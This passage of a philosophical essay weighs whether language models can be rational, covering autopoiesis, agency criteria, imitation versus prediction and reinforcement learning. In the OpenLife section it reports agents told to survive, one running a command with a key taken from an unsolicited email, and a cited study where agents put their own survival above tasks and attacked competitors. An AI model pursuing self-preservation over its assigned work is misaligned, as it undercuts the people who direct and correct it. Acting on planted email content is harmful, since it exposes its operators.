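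Jaeger would object that the engineers imposed those standards. But natural selection is also external to the organism it shapes, since no bee chose the purpose of its dance. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, and their journey plainly has a purpose although it kills them. Selection explains this easily, because salmon that made the journey left descendants, but an account based on self-maintenance has to stretch the "self" to include the fish's offspring. Jaeger does this in a footnote, where he explains self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and relatives. That is an explanation by selection, so he can't dismiss selection as a source of purposes in machines merely because it is external.

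Suppose a living cell came together by pure chance, like the accidental version of Ned Block's conversation machine. On Millikan's theory, which explains functions by past selection, the cell's parts would have no functions because it has no ancestors, yet it would still starve without food. Self-maintenance therefore seems to explain better what it is for something to need food, though selection seems to explain better what it is for a signal to be wrong. The two theories may be about different things, and if so, a trained model could have standards of correctness without having needs.

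That would leave part of Vervaeke's argument standing. A heart has a function and can fail at it, but nobody thinks the heart minds.

### Does staying alive make anyone care about truth?

Suppose a rustle in the grass is a snake one time in a hundred. An animal loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 1,000 by being bitten. If it ignores the rustle, it loses an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so it should run every time. An animal convinced that every rustle is a snake will do well, even though it is wrong 99% of the time.

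A common objection to theories like Vervaeke's is that survival rewards useful beliefs, and a useful belief can be false. An animal that overestimates a danger may survive because it runs, but an animal that correctly estimated the risk at 1% would also run. Survival therefore doesn't require the false belief, though it doesn't penalise it either. If a crude alarm takes less energy to maintain than an accurate estimate, selection will favour the crude alarm.

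Vervaeke largely agrees. In *Embodied Embedded RR as Dynamical Developmental GI*, a lecture from *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he says that relevance realization is governed by efficiency and resilience, not by truth or logical validity. In his essay on meaning, he adds that the same process makes people prone to self-deception, because they have to ignore most of what is around them to act at all and can't know in advance whether they are ignoring the right things.

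Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for rationality, even for Vervaeke, because it gives an organism a reason to care about survival rather than truth. In the conversation, he says people come to value truth for its own sake because they grow up among others who hold them to account for what they say, and he thinks machines would need the same. This is plausible, but if accountability to other people is what makes someone care about truth, Vervaeke needs a further reason to think that only a self-maintaining system can be accountable. Perhaps he would say that blame and correction mean nothing to a system that has nothing to lose. A defender of machines could reply that correction already changes how a model behaves, and ask what else correction would need to do.

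A mathematician with a fatal illness who no longer cares whether she lives might refuse treatment and spend her last weeks looking for a gap in a proof. She would be as rational as anyone, even though her survival would play no part in her reasons. Jaeger remarks that it takes people considerable effort to override the drive to live, but the effort is irrelevant if they can still reason well afterwards.

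A better reply is that the argument is about her body and her history, not what she wants. Her body goes on making itself whatever she decides, and her interest in proofs grew out of a life in which things mattered to her from birth. Both points are true, but the first shows only that she is alive, and the second is about how her concern began. If a concern can outlast the need it grew from and guide her reasoning without it, it's fair to ask whether a concern could begin in some other way. Vervaeke has not shown that this is impossible, though nobody has a clear example of it happening.

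### Giving a damn

Many people who reject the biology accept that rationality involves caring. John Haugeland, who drew the comparison with diamonds, complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and he thought that understanding even a simple story often takes a sense of what pride or shame would mean in one's own life. In Faggella's interview *AI Is a “Deep Fake of Intelligence”*, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon similarly says that language models can simulate language convincingly without wanting anything or caring what is true.

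Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation and classification, which computers do very well. Judgment also involves a commitment to the world that the calculation is about, so someone with judgment will give up a tidy result that doesn't fit the facts. Suppose a blood test shows a potassium level that should have stopped the patient's heart, but the patient is sitting up and talking. A doctor with judgment suspects the sample. A program could contain a rule for this case, but Smith's point is that the doctor cared about the patient's condition all along and treated the number only as evidence of it. Smith thought that neither deep learning nor any of the successors proposed at the time would produce judgment.

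Haugeland and Smith support the claim that a rational system must care about truth, but neither ties caring to metabolism. Haugeland thinks caring depends on having a life one can make a success or a mess of, and Smith thinks it depends on holding oneself responsible to the world. Someone can therefore accept their criticism of computers and still reject Vervaeke's claim that caring requires a self-making body.

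It is harder to say what caring about the truth adds to reasoning well. Caring can be understood as a stable set of dispositions: someone who cares about the truth looks for mistakes without being told to, accepts correction even when it is to their disadvantage, and does not settle for an answer that merely pleases. Training could in principle produce these dispositions, and researchers can test for them. If caring is something further, such as a feeling of concern, those who think rationality requires it have to explain why reasoning without it would be defective. An auditor may feel nothing about a company's accounts and still check them properly. Vervaeke would probably say that she cares about her fee or her reputation, and that her honesty is only as reliable as those incentives. This is a good reason to want an interest in the truth that doesn't depend on such incentives, but it is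 a reason about reliability, which is a matter of dispositions.

In his 2025 lecture, Vervaeke describes the core of rationality as "caring about how you care". He doubts that engineers can supply this by adding a checker to a model. In the conversation, he discusses a system that monitored a model for hallucinations, which are false statements the model makes up. He objects that the monitor would have to be clever enough to recognise a hallucination, that something would then have to monitor the monitor, and that checking every action would take far too long. This objection is too strong, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right with one multiplication and no second checker. The objection is more convincing for open questions, such as whether a historical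 explanation is fair, where judging an answer can be as hard as producing one.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "rational". *Rationality and relevance realization* treats rationality as something an organism develops from the bottom up in a particular environment, by repeatedly working out what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues describe a basic form of rational behaviour that all living things share, including bacteria. By that standard a bacterium is rational and a language model isn't, however capable the model is. But the original reason for saying the model isn't rational was that it doesn't examine its beliefs or worry about deceiving itself, and a bacterium doesn't either. Anyone who mixes the two standards will conclude that machines aren't rational simply because they aren't alive.

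### Children and machines

People also get much of their sense of relevance from others. A medical student looking at an X-ray sees grey smudges until a teacher points out which ones matter. Children learn what is dangerous, rude or interesting largely by watching adults and being corrected. If a sense of relevance learned from others were always mere imitation, much of human education would produce only imitation too.

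Vervaeke's theory offers a way to distinguish a child from a model. A baby is hungry and frightened before anyone teaches it anything, so what it learns later connects with things that already matter to it. A model has no such starting point. This difference is real, but it matters only to someone who already accepts that needs come from self-maintenance. It also doesn't settle how far a system can outgrow what it took from others, which children do to different degrees.

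Vervaeke thinks future AI is better compared to children than to tools. He rejects the idea that people have some "secret sauce" that no machine could ever have. He says he works with people who are trying to build artificial autopoiesis that supports thinking, systems that can reflect on their own thinking, and machines that belong to societies in which they answer to one another. He believes that combining these projects might produce a system that is really rational. His claim is therefore about the machines of 2023 and others built like them. He thinks more training of the same sort would not make them rational.

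Jaeger is much more doubtful. He accepts that programs can simulate self-producing systems, and notes that researchers have done so in simple grid-based models since John von Neumann. But he thinks a simulated cell is not alive, because it doesn't build the hardware it runs on, and he expects any artificial general intelligence to come from a biology laboratory. Vervaeke makes a related point when he says that virtual tornadoes don't generate wind.

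The comparison with tornadoes has limits, because a simulated calculator produces real sums even though a simulated storm moves no air. Reasoning seems closer to calculation, since what matters is whether the steps lead to the right conclusions. Needs seem more like the wind, since a program that displays a falling energy level doesn't thereby need energy, and its designer can reset the number at any time. If Vervaeke is right that reasoning depends on needs, then to reason, a machine would have to be at real risk of breaking down and act to prevent it.

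## Can an artificial system maintain itself?

Some robots return to their chargers before their batteries run out, and some programs have to pay for the computing they use. Both help keep themselves running, but people still build and repair them and supply the electricity. Vervaeke thinks only a self-maintaining system can be rational. If he is right, whether a machine can be rational depends partly on how much of this work it would have to do for itself to count as self-maintaining.

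### What a cell does

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s. A cell makes its own working parts and the membrane that holds them together, and it keeps replacing both as they wear out. A car factory makes cars, but other companies build its walls and machines.

An autopoietic system still needs things from outside. Some people say that a language model can't be alive because it depends on machines and code it did not make. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) replies that no known organism is self-sufficient, and that people can't even make all the amino acids they need. He is right, but a bacterium that takes sugar from a pond still assembles itself, and needing materials is different from needing someone else to do the assembly.

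Hintze thinks language models come close to autopoiesis, since they already write code and training data that developers use to make language models. Each model also has a boundary of sorts, since it is a file on a computer, though he grants that the model doesn't build that boundary. This seems generous, because a model that writes training data for its successor is helping to make a different model, and its own parameters don't change.

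### Three conditions for being an agent

In 2009 the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran, with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, proposed three conditions that something must meet to be an agent. Fourie (2026) summarises them in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a bacterium does but a constellation doesn't. Normativity means that what the system needs to keep existing determines what is good or bad for it. Interactional asymmetry means that the system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, as a gull, unlike a leaf, does when it adjusts its wings in the wind.

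Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail the condition of asymmetry. A model is not the product of its own activity, and that activity doesn't directly affect it, because its numerical parameters stay fixed while it produces text. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, add that people have to keep a model in existence. They also explain that a model fails the condition of normativity because the standard that shaped it, the loss function used to score its predictions in training, is entirely external to its own operation.

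As for asymmetry, a chatbot does not start its conversations, since it does nothing until someone types. This failure seems only partial, because a chatbot can steer a conversation once it has begun, and developers can set a model to run on a schedule.

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models do things that take a lot of intelligence in people. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", able to carry out purposeful tasks without having any purposes of its own. Their conclusion is about agency, and it applies to rationality only if rationality requires this kind of agency.

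Their verdict on individuality also depends on what we count as part of the system. A conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it changes the text the model works from. If a program saves notes and loads them the next day, and we count those notes as part of the system, the system's activity affects what it becomes.

### Information a system needs to survive

Applying the three conditions takes judgment, whereas the physicists Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) offer a measurement in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. Many things carry information about their surroundings in the sense that the two are correlated, as tree rings are with past rainfall. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful to a system only if the system would be worse at keeping itself in existence without it.

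One of their examples is a population of birds that hide food in a forest and remember where. If we move each bird to another bird's part of the forest, the birds and the forest stay the same, but the birds' memories no longer match their hiding places. After a year, more of the birds will have died than if we had left them where they were. Rocks moved between fields in the same way last just as long as before. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but any warm ocean with cool air above it can provide that, so if we swap hurricanes between such places, an hour later they will be much the same as if we had not moved them.

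The calculation has three steps:

1. Describe how the states of the system, x, go together with the states of its surroundings, y, as a joint probability p(x, y).
2. Scramble the correlation by replacing p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). Each state of the system is as common as before, and so is each state of the surroundings, but the two are now paired at random.
3. Let both versions run for the same length of time and compare how well the system has kept itself in existence:

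ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

The viability function V measures the degree to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use negative entropy, V = Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is now the probability of each state at the end of the run. Negative entropy is high when the system is confined to a few states. An organism has to be confined in this way because very few of the possible arrangements of its atoms are alive. They also allow a simpler choice, the probability that the system can still function.

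Here is an invented case that uses the simpler choice. A forager survives the winter 90% of the time with its information intact, and 40% of the time with it scrambled, when it finds food only by luck. Then

ΔV = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50,

so what the forager knows about its surroundings is worth 50 percentage points of survival. The value can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects food correctly and swims away from it, and this bacterium would do better with its information scrambled.

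ΔV is the value of the information. The amount is measured separately, as the least correlation that would keep the system just as viable. In a computer model, food was placed in one of five places in a row, and an agent started in the middle with exact knowledge of where the food was, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent could eat at once if the food was in any of the three middle places, so knowing which of the three made no difference, and only about 1.37 bits affected its survival.

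If we scramble a chatbot by sending each user the answer to someone else's question, the answers become useless, but the server still draws electricity and the chatbot is still running an hour later, so ΔV is about zero. The chatbot may hold more accurate information than any forager, but over that hour none of it is meaningful to the chatbot in this sense.

Over a year, however, ΔV could be positive, because customers would leave and the company would shut the chatbot down. ΔV would also be positive for a kitchen thermometer if its owner will have it scrapped once the readings go wrong. This raises a problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's suggestion that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of meaningful information. Their measure captures whether a system's existence depends on its information, but not who maintains the system, which in the thermometer's case is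 entirely its owner. The measure is therefore more useful together with something like the individuality condition than as a replacement for it.

### Robots that look after their batteries

Homeostasis is the regulation by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature within workable limits. Engineers can give a learning agent something similar. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews this approach. The designer chooses some internal variables, such as battery charge, heat or strain on the motors, and gives each an acceptable range. The agent pays a cost, c, that grows as the variables leave their ranges, and it learns to maximise

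r = r_task − λc,

where r_task is the reward for its ordinary work and λ sets how much the cost counts.

Suppose a delivery robot should keep its charge above 20%, with a penalty of 1 for each percentage point below that. The next delivery would bring a reward of 5 but leave the battery at 12%, for a penalty of 8. If the penalty's weight, λ, is 1, the delivery is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and the robot does better to recharge. If λ is 0.1, the delivery is worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, and the robot makes the delivery.

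Candia-Rivera suggests that a reward of this form may prevent success at the task from offsetting serious internal problems. If the penalty is simply subtracted from the task reward, this holds only when the penalty is large enough. With a λ of 1, the robot would still go out with a failing battery to make a delivery worth 50.

Such a robot keeps its charge within a range by its own behaviour. It does more than a program that tracks a falling number on a screen, because its battery can actually run out. People still supply the electricity, charger, spare parts and repairs, and they also set the ranges and λ. Failure is also less serious for the robot than for a cell, because a cell that stops working falls apart, while a robot with a flat battery stays intact and can run again once someone recharges it.

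### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on the open internet, is the most ambitious attempt so far to make language models maintain themselves. The researchers ran six agents for about twelve weeks. Each agent combined a language model, such as Claude or Gemini, with a long-term memory, software tools and access to online services. Every use of the model cost money from a budget, and the researchers counted running out as death. They gave the agents no task and left them to earn the money they needed to keep running.

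None of the agents managed to maintain itself. The starting balance of $600 ran out before any of them earned enough to continue, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and put on sale, which was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

The agents did some things that look like self-maintenance. One agent accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. They also wrote and revised files that described who they were and how to act. The system loaded these files whenever it woke the agents. Because the underlying model kept nothing between sessions, the files were most of what made one agent different from another running on the same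 model. An OpenLife agent's activity therefore shapes what it becomes, which partly answers Barandiaran and Almendros on individuality.

But people did most of the maintenance. They created accounts, repaired failures, made changes the agents requested and paid the bills, while other companies had made most of the models and kept them running. Early in the experiment, the system woke sami every five minutes through the night, at a few cents a time, which used up most of sami's daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval, though they later let the agents set it. Death was also only an accounting rule, which the researchers suspended when the money ran out. Once the allowance arrived regardless of what an agent did, scrambling the agent's information would probably have made little difference to whether it kept running, although nobody tried this.

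The agents may have failed to earn money partly because websites ask for phone numbers and proof that the user is human, which makes it hard for any program to open an account or get paid. But Masumori and colleagues also blame the agents. They observe that language models that solve assigned problems well are much worse at finding the problems they need to solve to keep going. They do not claim to have achieved autopoiesis.

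The agents became more active of their own accord. At first nearly all their messages in the project's chat were responses to a person or another agent. Later most were spontaneous, meaning that nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. This is weak evidence for the asymmetry condition, because the researchers had changed the agents' instructions in late April. They deleted a line, standard in the software they were using, that told the agent to have no goals of its own and not to pursue self-preservation, and instead described it as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous messages rose steeply afterwards, and Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. Imitation is therefore hard to rule out, since language models have learned from much fiction in which artificial beings want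 to survive, and a model given this description may simply write what such a character would write.

### Models that have descendants

Hintze tested whether a language model can reproduce, which is a separate question from whether it can stay in existence. He used the definition of life as a system capable of Darwinian evolution, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success. In a closed test environment, very small language models met all three requirements. They produced offspring that reproduced in turn and inherited their mutations, and selection made them better at copying themselves. A full-sized model is much harder to copy by having it teach its offspring. When Hintze tried this with one of the smallest models in ordinary use, the offspring's scores on standard tests exceeded chance by only about a third as much as its parent's.

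In these experiments, a lineage persists, but no individual model does anything to keep itself running. Reproduction and self-maintenance can occur separately in nature too, since a mule maintains itself for decades and usually has no offspring. The models' output and code did part of the copying, but the test environment carried out every step, and people supplied the environment, the computers and the power. Another language model wrote the first ancestor under Hintze's direction.

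Hintze compares this dependence to that of a virus, which uses the machinery of its host cell. The comparison supports his claim that the models meet the Darwinian definition of life without its usual requirement that life be chemical. It doesn't show that they are autopoietic, because a virus does not feed or repair itself. A model could therefore be alive by Hintze's definition and still have none of the needs that Vervaeke's argument requires.

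Hintze gave a lineage of models 100 facts to carry, such as the capital of France, and selected only for fast and accurate copying, not for the ability to answer questions about the facts. The ancestor answered all 100 correctly, and after 300 steps the lineage answered 84. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms, the facts were information without meaning for these models, and selection did not preserve them. If a machine had to maintain itself, that need alone would protect only the truths its existence depended on.

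### Whose goal is it?

In all of these systems, a person decided that persistence should matter. Many people think such a goal can never be the system's own. Candia-Rivera writes that artificial agents act without genuine concern because their designers impose their objectives. The robot makes this plausible, since its designer could set λ to zero, or reward it for draining its battery, and it would learn the new goal just as readily. Nobody can edit a bacterium's need for sugar in this way, because the need follows from how the bacterium works.

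The opposite answer is that it doesn't matter where a goal came from. A cell that came together by chance would still need food. A bacterium that chemists had built to seek sugar would likewise starve without it, and it would be odd to say that the need belonged to the chemists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition fits this answer, since they deliberately ignore a system's origin and history and consider only how it interacts with its surroundings now. They admit that the researcher chooses the viability function, which may seem to let an outside goal back in. They reply that a system must exist to achieve almost any other goal, so existence is the least arbitrary thing to measure.

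The second answer is better, but it offers machine builders less support than it may seem to. It counts a designed goal as the system's own if the system depends on reaching it and does the work itself. The chemists' bacterium meets both conditions, because if it stops seeking sugar, nobody steps in and it dies. The robot meets them in a small way, since it has a real battery and takes itself to the charger. The OpenLife agents were instructed to survive, but someone else paid when they failed.

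A model might also acquire a goal of survival that no designer chose. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two of them put language-model agents in a simulated world with scarce resources. Some agents put their own survival above their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. Masumori and colleagues think this shows that a disposition towards self-maintenance may already be latent in the models. The models may also have picked up this behaviour from human writing, where people who are short of food often act the same way.

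## Does learning from human text confine a model to imitation?

A sceptic can say that a language model picked up any of its behaviour from people, as the agents that attacked their competitors for scarce resources may have done. Many people also conclude that imitation limits a model's ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, says that a model that imitates a demonstrator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". If that is right, no amount of human text could produce a model that outdoes the people who wrote it, and a model that seemed to do so would have to be repeating someone.

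### What the training rewards

A base model learns by adjusting its numbers to make one quantity as small as possible:

L = average of −log p(next token),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "Paris is in France" and treat each word as a token. Suppose that after "Paris" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.2, then gives "in" 0.5 and "France" 0.8. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average is 0.84. If training raises the probability of "France" to 0.95, the last term falls to 0.05 and the average to 0.78. A token that the model considered certain adds nothing to L, while one that it gave a chance of 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9 before averaging, so confident mistakes are expensive.

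Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If the text said that Paris was in Spain, the model would do better by predicting "Spain".

During this training, the model always predicts from the true text so far, even where it would have written something else. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts this method, called teacher forcing, with ordinary use, in which the model continues from its own words. Prediction training therefore gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, though it does show the model how people recover from theirs.

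### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting people is harder than being them, whereas *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* and similar criticisms make copying people sound fairly undemanding. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,051 = 83 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model predicting the text from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it. The example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, although Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to factor the products of large primes.

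Much ordinary text is, to some degree, harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. A writer may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Predicting which mistakes a person will make requires knowing that person well, and an actress can reproduce those mistakes on stage without being as careless as the person she plays.

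Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the difficulty of the task doesn't show how capable the system is, just as an exam with impossible questions doesn't make the students brilliant. A model might get a low loss by copying common patterns while predicting the factors of large numbers badly, since those make up a tiny part of the text. Training a model to predict also doesn't settle whether its internal mechanism resembles a forecaster or a mimic.

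These objections are right, but Yudkowsky can still answer *What Broke & Why*. Training keeps rewarding improvement after the model reaches the level of the writers it learns from, so the objective does not limit the model to human ability. Experiments have to determine how far a real model gets beyond that level.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, thinks that getting better at predicting text would not make a language model intelligent. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models have none. Patel suggests that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replies that this doesn't count, because predicting tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive. He says that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model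 has no way to detect that it said the wrong thing.

He also says that the models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. One apprentice weather forecaster might make predictions and then look out of the window, while another only reads old bulletins and learns to write similar ones. If all the bulletins overestimate the chance of rain, the second apprentice will learn to overestimate it too.

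The contrast is less sharp than Sutton makes it, because people also write down what happened. The second apprentice can learn how often the bulletins were wrong if the archive also contains the next day's reports of flooded streets. But the apprentice can't use the archive to try something and see the result. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) borrow an example about traffic lights in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. A system that has watched many of them can predict that red follows yellow, but this doesn't tell it what to do when the light breaks or how to make the light change.

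Sutton also points out that a model's parameters don't change after training, so it learns nothing lasting when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. Patel answers that a reasoning model can drop one approach to a mathematics problem and start another. This does change the model's behaviour, but the change ends with the conversation unless another program stores the result.

Patel and Sutton also disagree about how people learn. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton accepts this but considers imitation a thin layer on top of trial and error. He says babies wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Even if he is right about squirrels,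 Henrich's example counts against treating copying as the opposite of intelligence, because the hunters copied first and then made improvements, which later generations copied too.

Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, where he grants that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks mathematics differs from learning about the physical world because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions and needs no observation. He has also given language models some credit overall, estimating in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

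### How a copier can beat the people it copies

Suppose three chess players each find the best move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The vote is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single player. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time.

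A model that predicts text written by many people can produce a vote of this kind without being designed to. If most players in a position choose the best move and the others choose various bad ones, a good predictor gives the best move the highest probability. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as the players did, so it blunders as often as they did. Near 0, it almost always picks the most common move, which in this case is the best one.

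Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that this difference matters. In their simplified setting, a perfect copy of k experts has the average of their probabilities,

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)],

and its expected score is therefore the average of their scores. An average can't exceed the best expert's score. At low temperature the copy can do better than the best expert, provided that the experts' errors differ enough for the right answer to come out on top.

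They tested this with chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess, kept only those between players below a certain rating, and trained small models to predict the text of the moves. They did not give the models the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The researchers used a strong chess program to see where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. This is roughly what we would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders.

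A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players had weaknesses in common, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters make. The researchers say that their result is about removing errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

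*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways a model can outdo its sources. People write more about what they know, so a model that learns who writes about what can answer legal questions as lawyers do and questions about codes as cryptographers do. A model can also combine facts that no single source had together. If one source names a politician's spouse and another gives that spouse's birthplace, a model that learned from both might say where the politician's spouse was born.

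Abreu and colleagues used invented facts so that their model's earlier learning could not affect the results. In the voting experiment, they simulated 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. The model reached over 80% accuracy because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the correct answer was usually the most common one even with a 20% share.

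A model can do all of this without noticing that an expert was wrong. It gives the most common answer whether or not that answer is true, which is a serious limitation outside chess because people often share misconceptions. A model that combines facts can go further and give an answer that appears nowhere in the text, but it still depends on people having written down those facts.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

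Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, supplies what Sutton says is missing. There is a right answer, because a program checks each response or runs the model's code against tests, and the model learns from its own attempts rather than from other people's. But training can only reward what the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a correct one. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt's score with the batch average, so if all 16 fail, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

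Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 2%, pass@1 is 2% and pass@256 is 99.4%. For a set of problems, researchers take the average. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
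|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on a first attempt, yet it has lost the ability to solve B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. A base model also solved nearly all the competition problems that its trained version solved.

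With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest school-level problems that a base model got right, 24 had at least one soundly reasoned solution. The researchers also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions and found the solutions quite typical of what the base model might write, although they did this for only two problems. In these experiments, reinforcement learning did not extend what a model could solve, but imitation did. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

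The replies have mostly disputed the inference from a falling pass@256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches and make it less likely to solve other problems. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems, they found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more went from solvable to unsolved. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult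 tests.

This is good evidence that a falling average can hide gains. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because the model may already have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only rarely. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. In a small experiment, they taught a network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. Training on the rare digits at first increased the range of images the network could classify correctly, but later reduced it as the network forgot the common ones. They argue that something similar happens in language models. Hard problems extend a model's range in fields where the base model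 is weak and has little to forget, but in mathematics, where it is already strong, forgetting can hide the same gain.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue that training only sharpens abilities a model already has. In their model, first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the knowledge was there from the start. The base model could already solve most of the problems within 256 attempts, but the rise to 96.9% is hardly evidence that nothing was added. Their other finding matters more for rationality. They planted mistakes in written reasoning and trained simple detectors, called probes, to find signs of them in the model's internal activity. Given one flawed and one sound passage, a probe rated the flawed one more likely to contain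 a mistake about 80% to 84% of the time. This rate hardly changed over the model's training, so the model became right more often without forming a clearer internal representation of mistakes.

On long tasks, greater reliability can lead to a new ability, though both sides tend to assume that reliability is the less impressive of the two. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will in practice never complete it, since it would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 60% of attempts. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) also proves, for a simplified kind of model, that prediction followed by reinforcement can succeed when the text contains too few useful examples for prediction alone to work. Reinforcement leads the model to write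 longer solutions, which allow it to generalise.

### Problems with no answer to copy

Most pass@k experiments used fairly small models. The largest models can be tested more directly, on problems whose answers were not available for them to learn.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a system in small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to act to find out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.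 The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. A model could not get close to either score by reciting, because the scored environments are not public, though developers may have trained their models on similar games. The gap between the scores shows how much a model's success can depend on the software around it.

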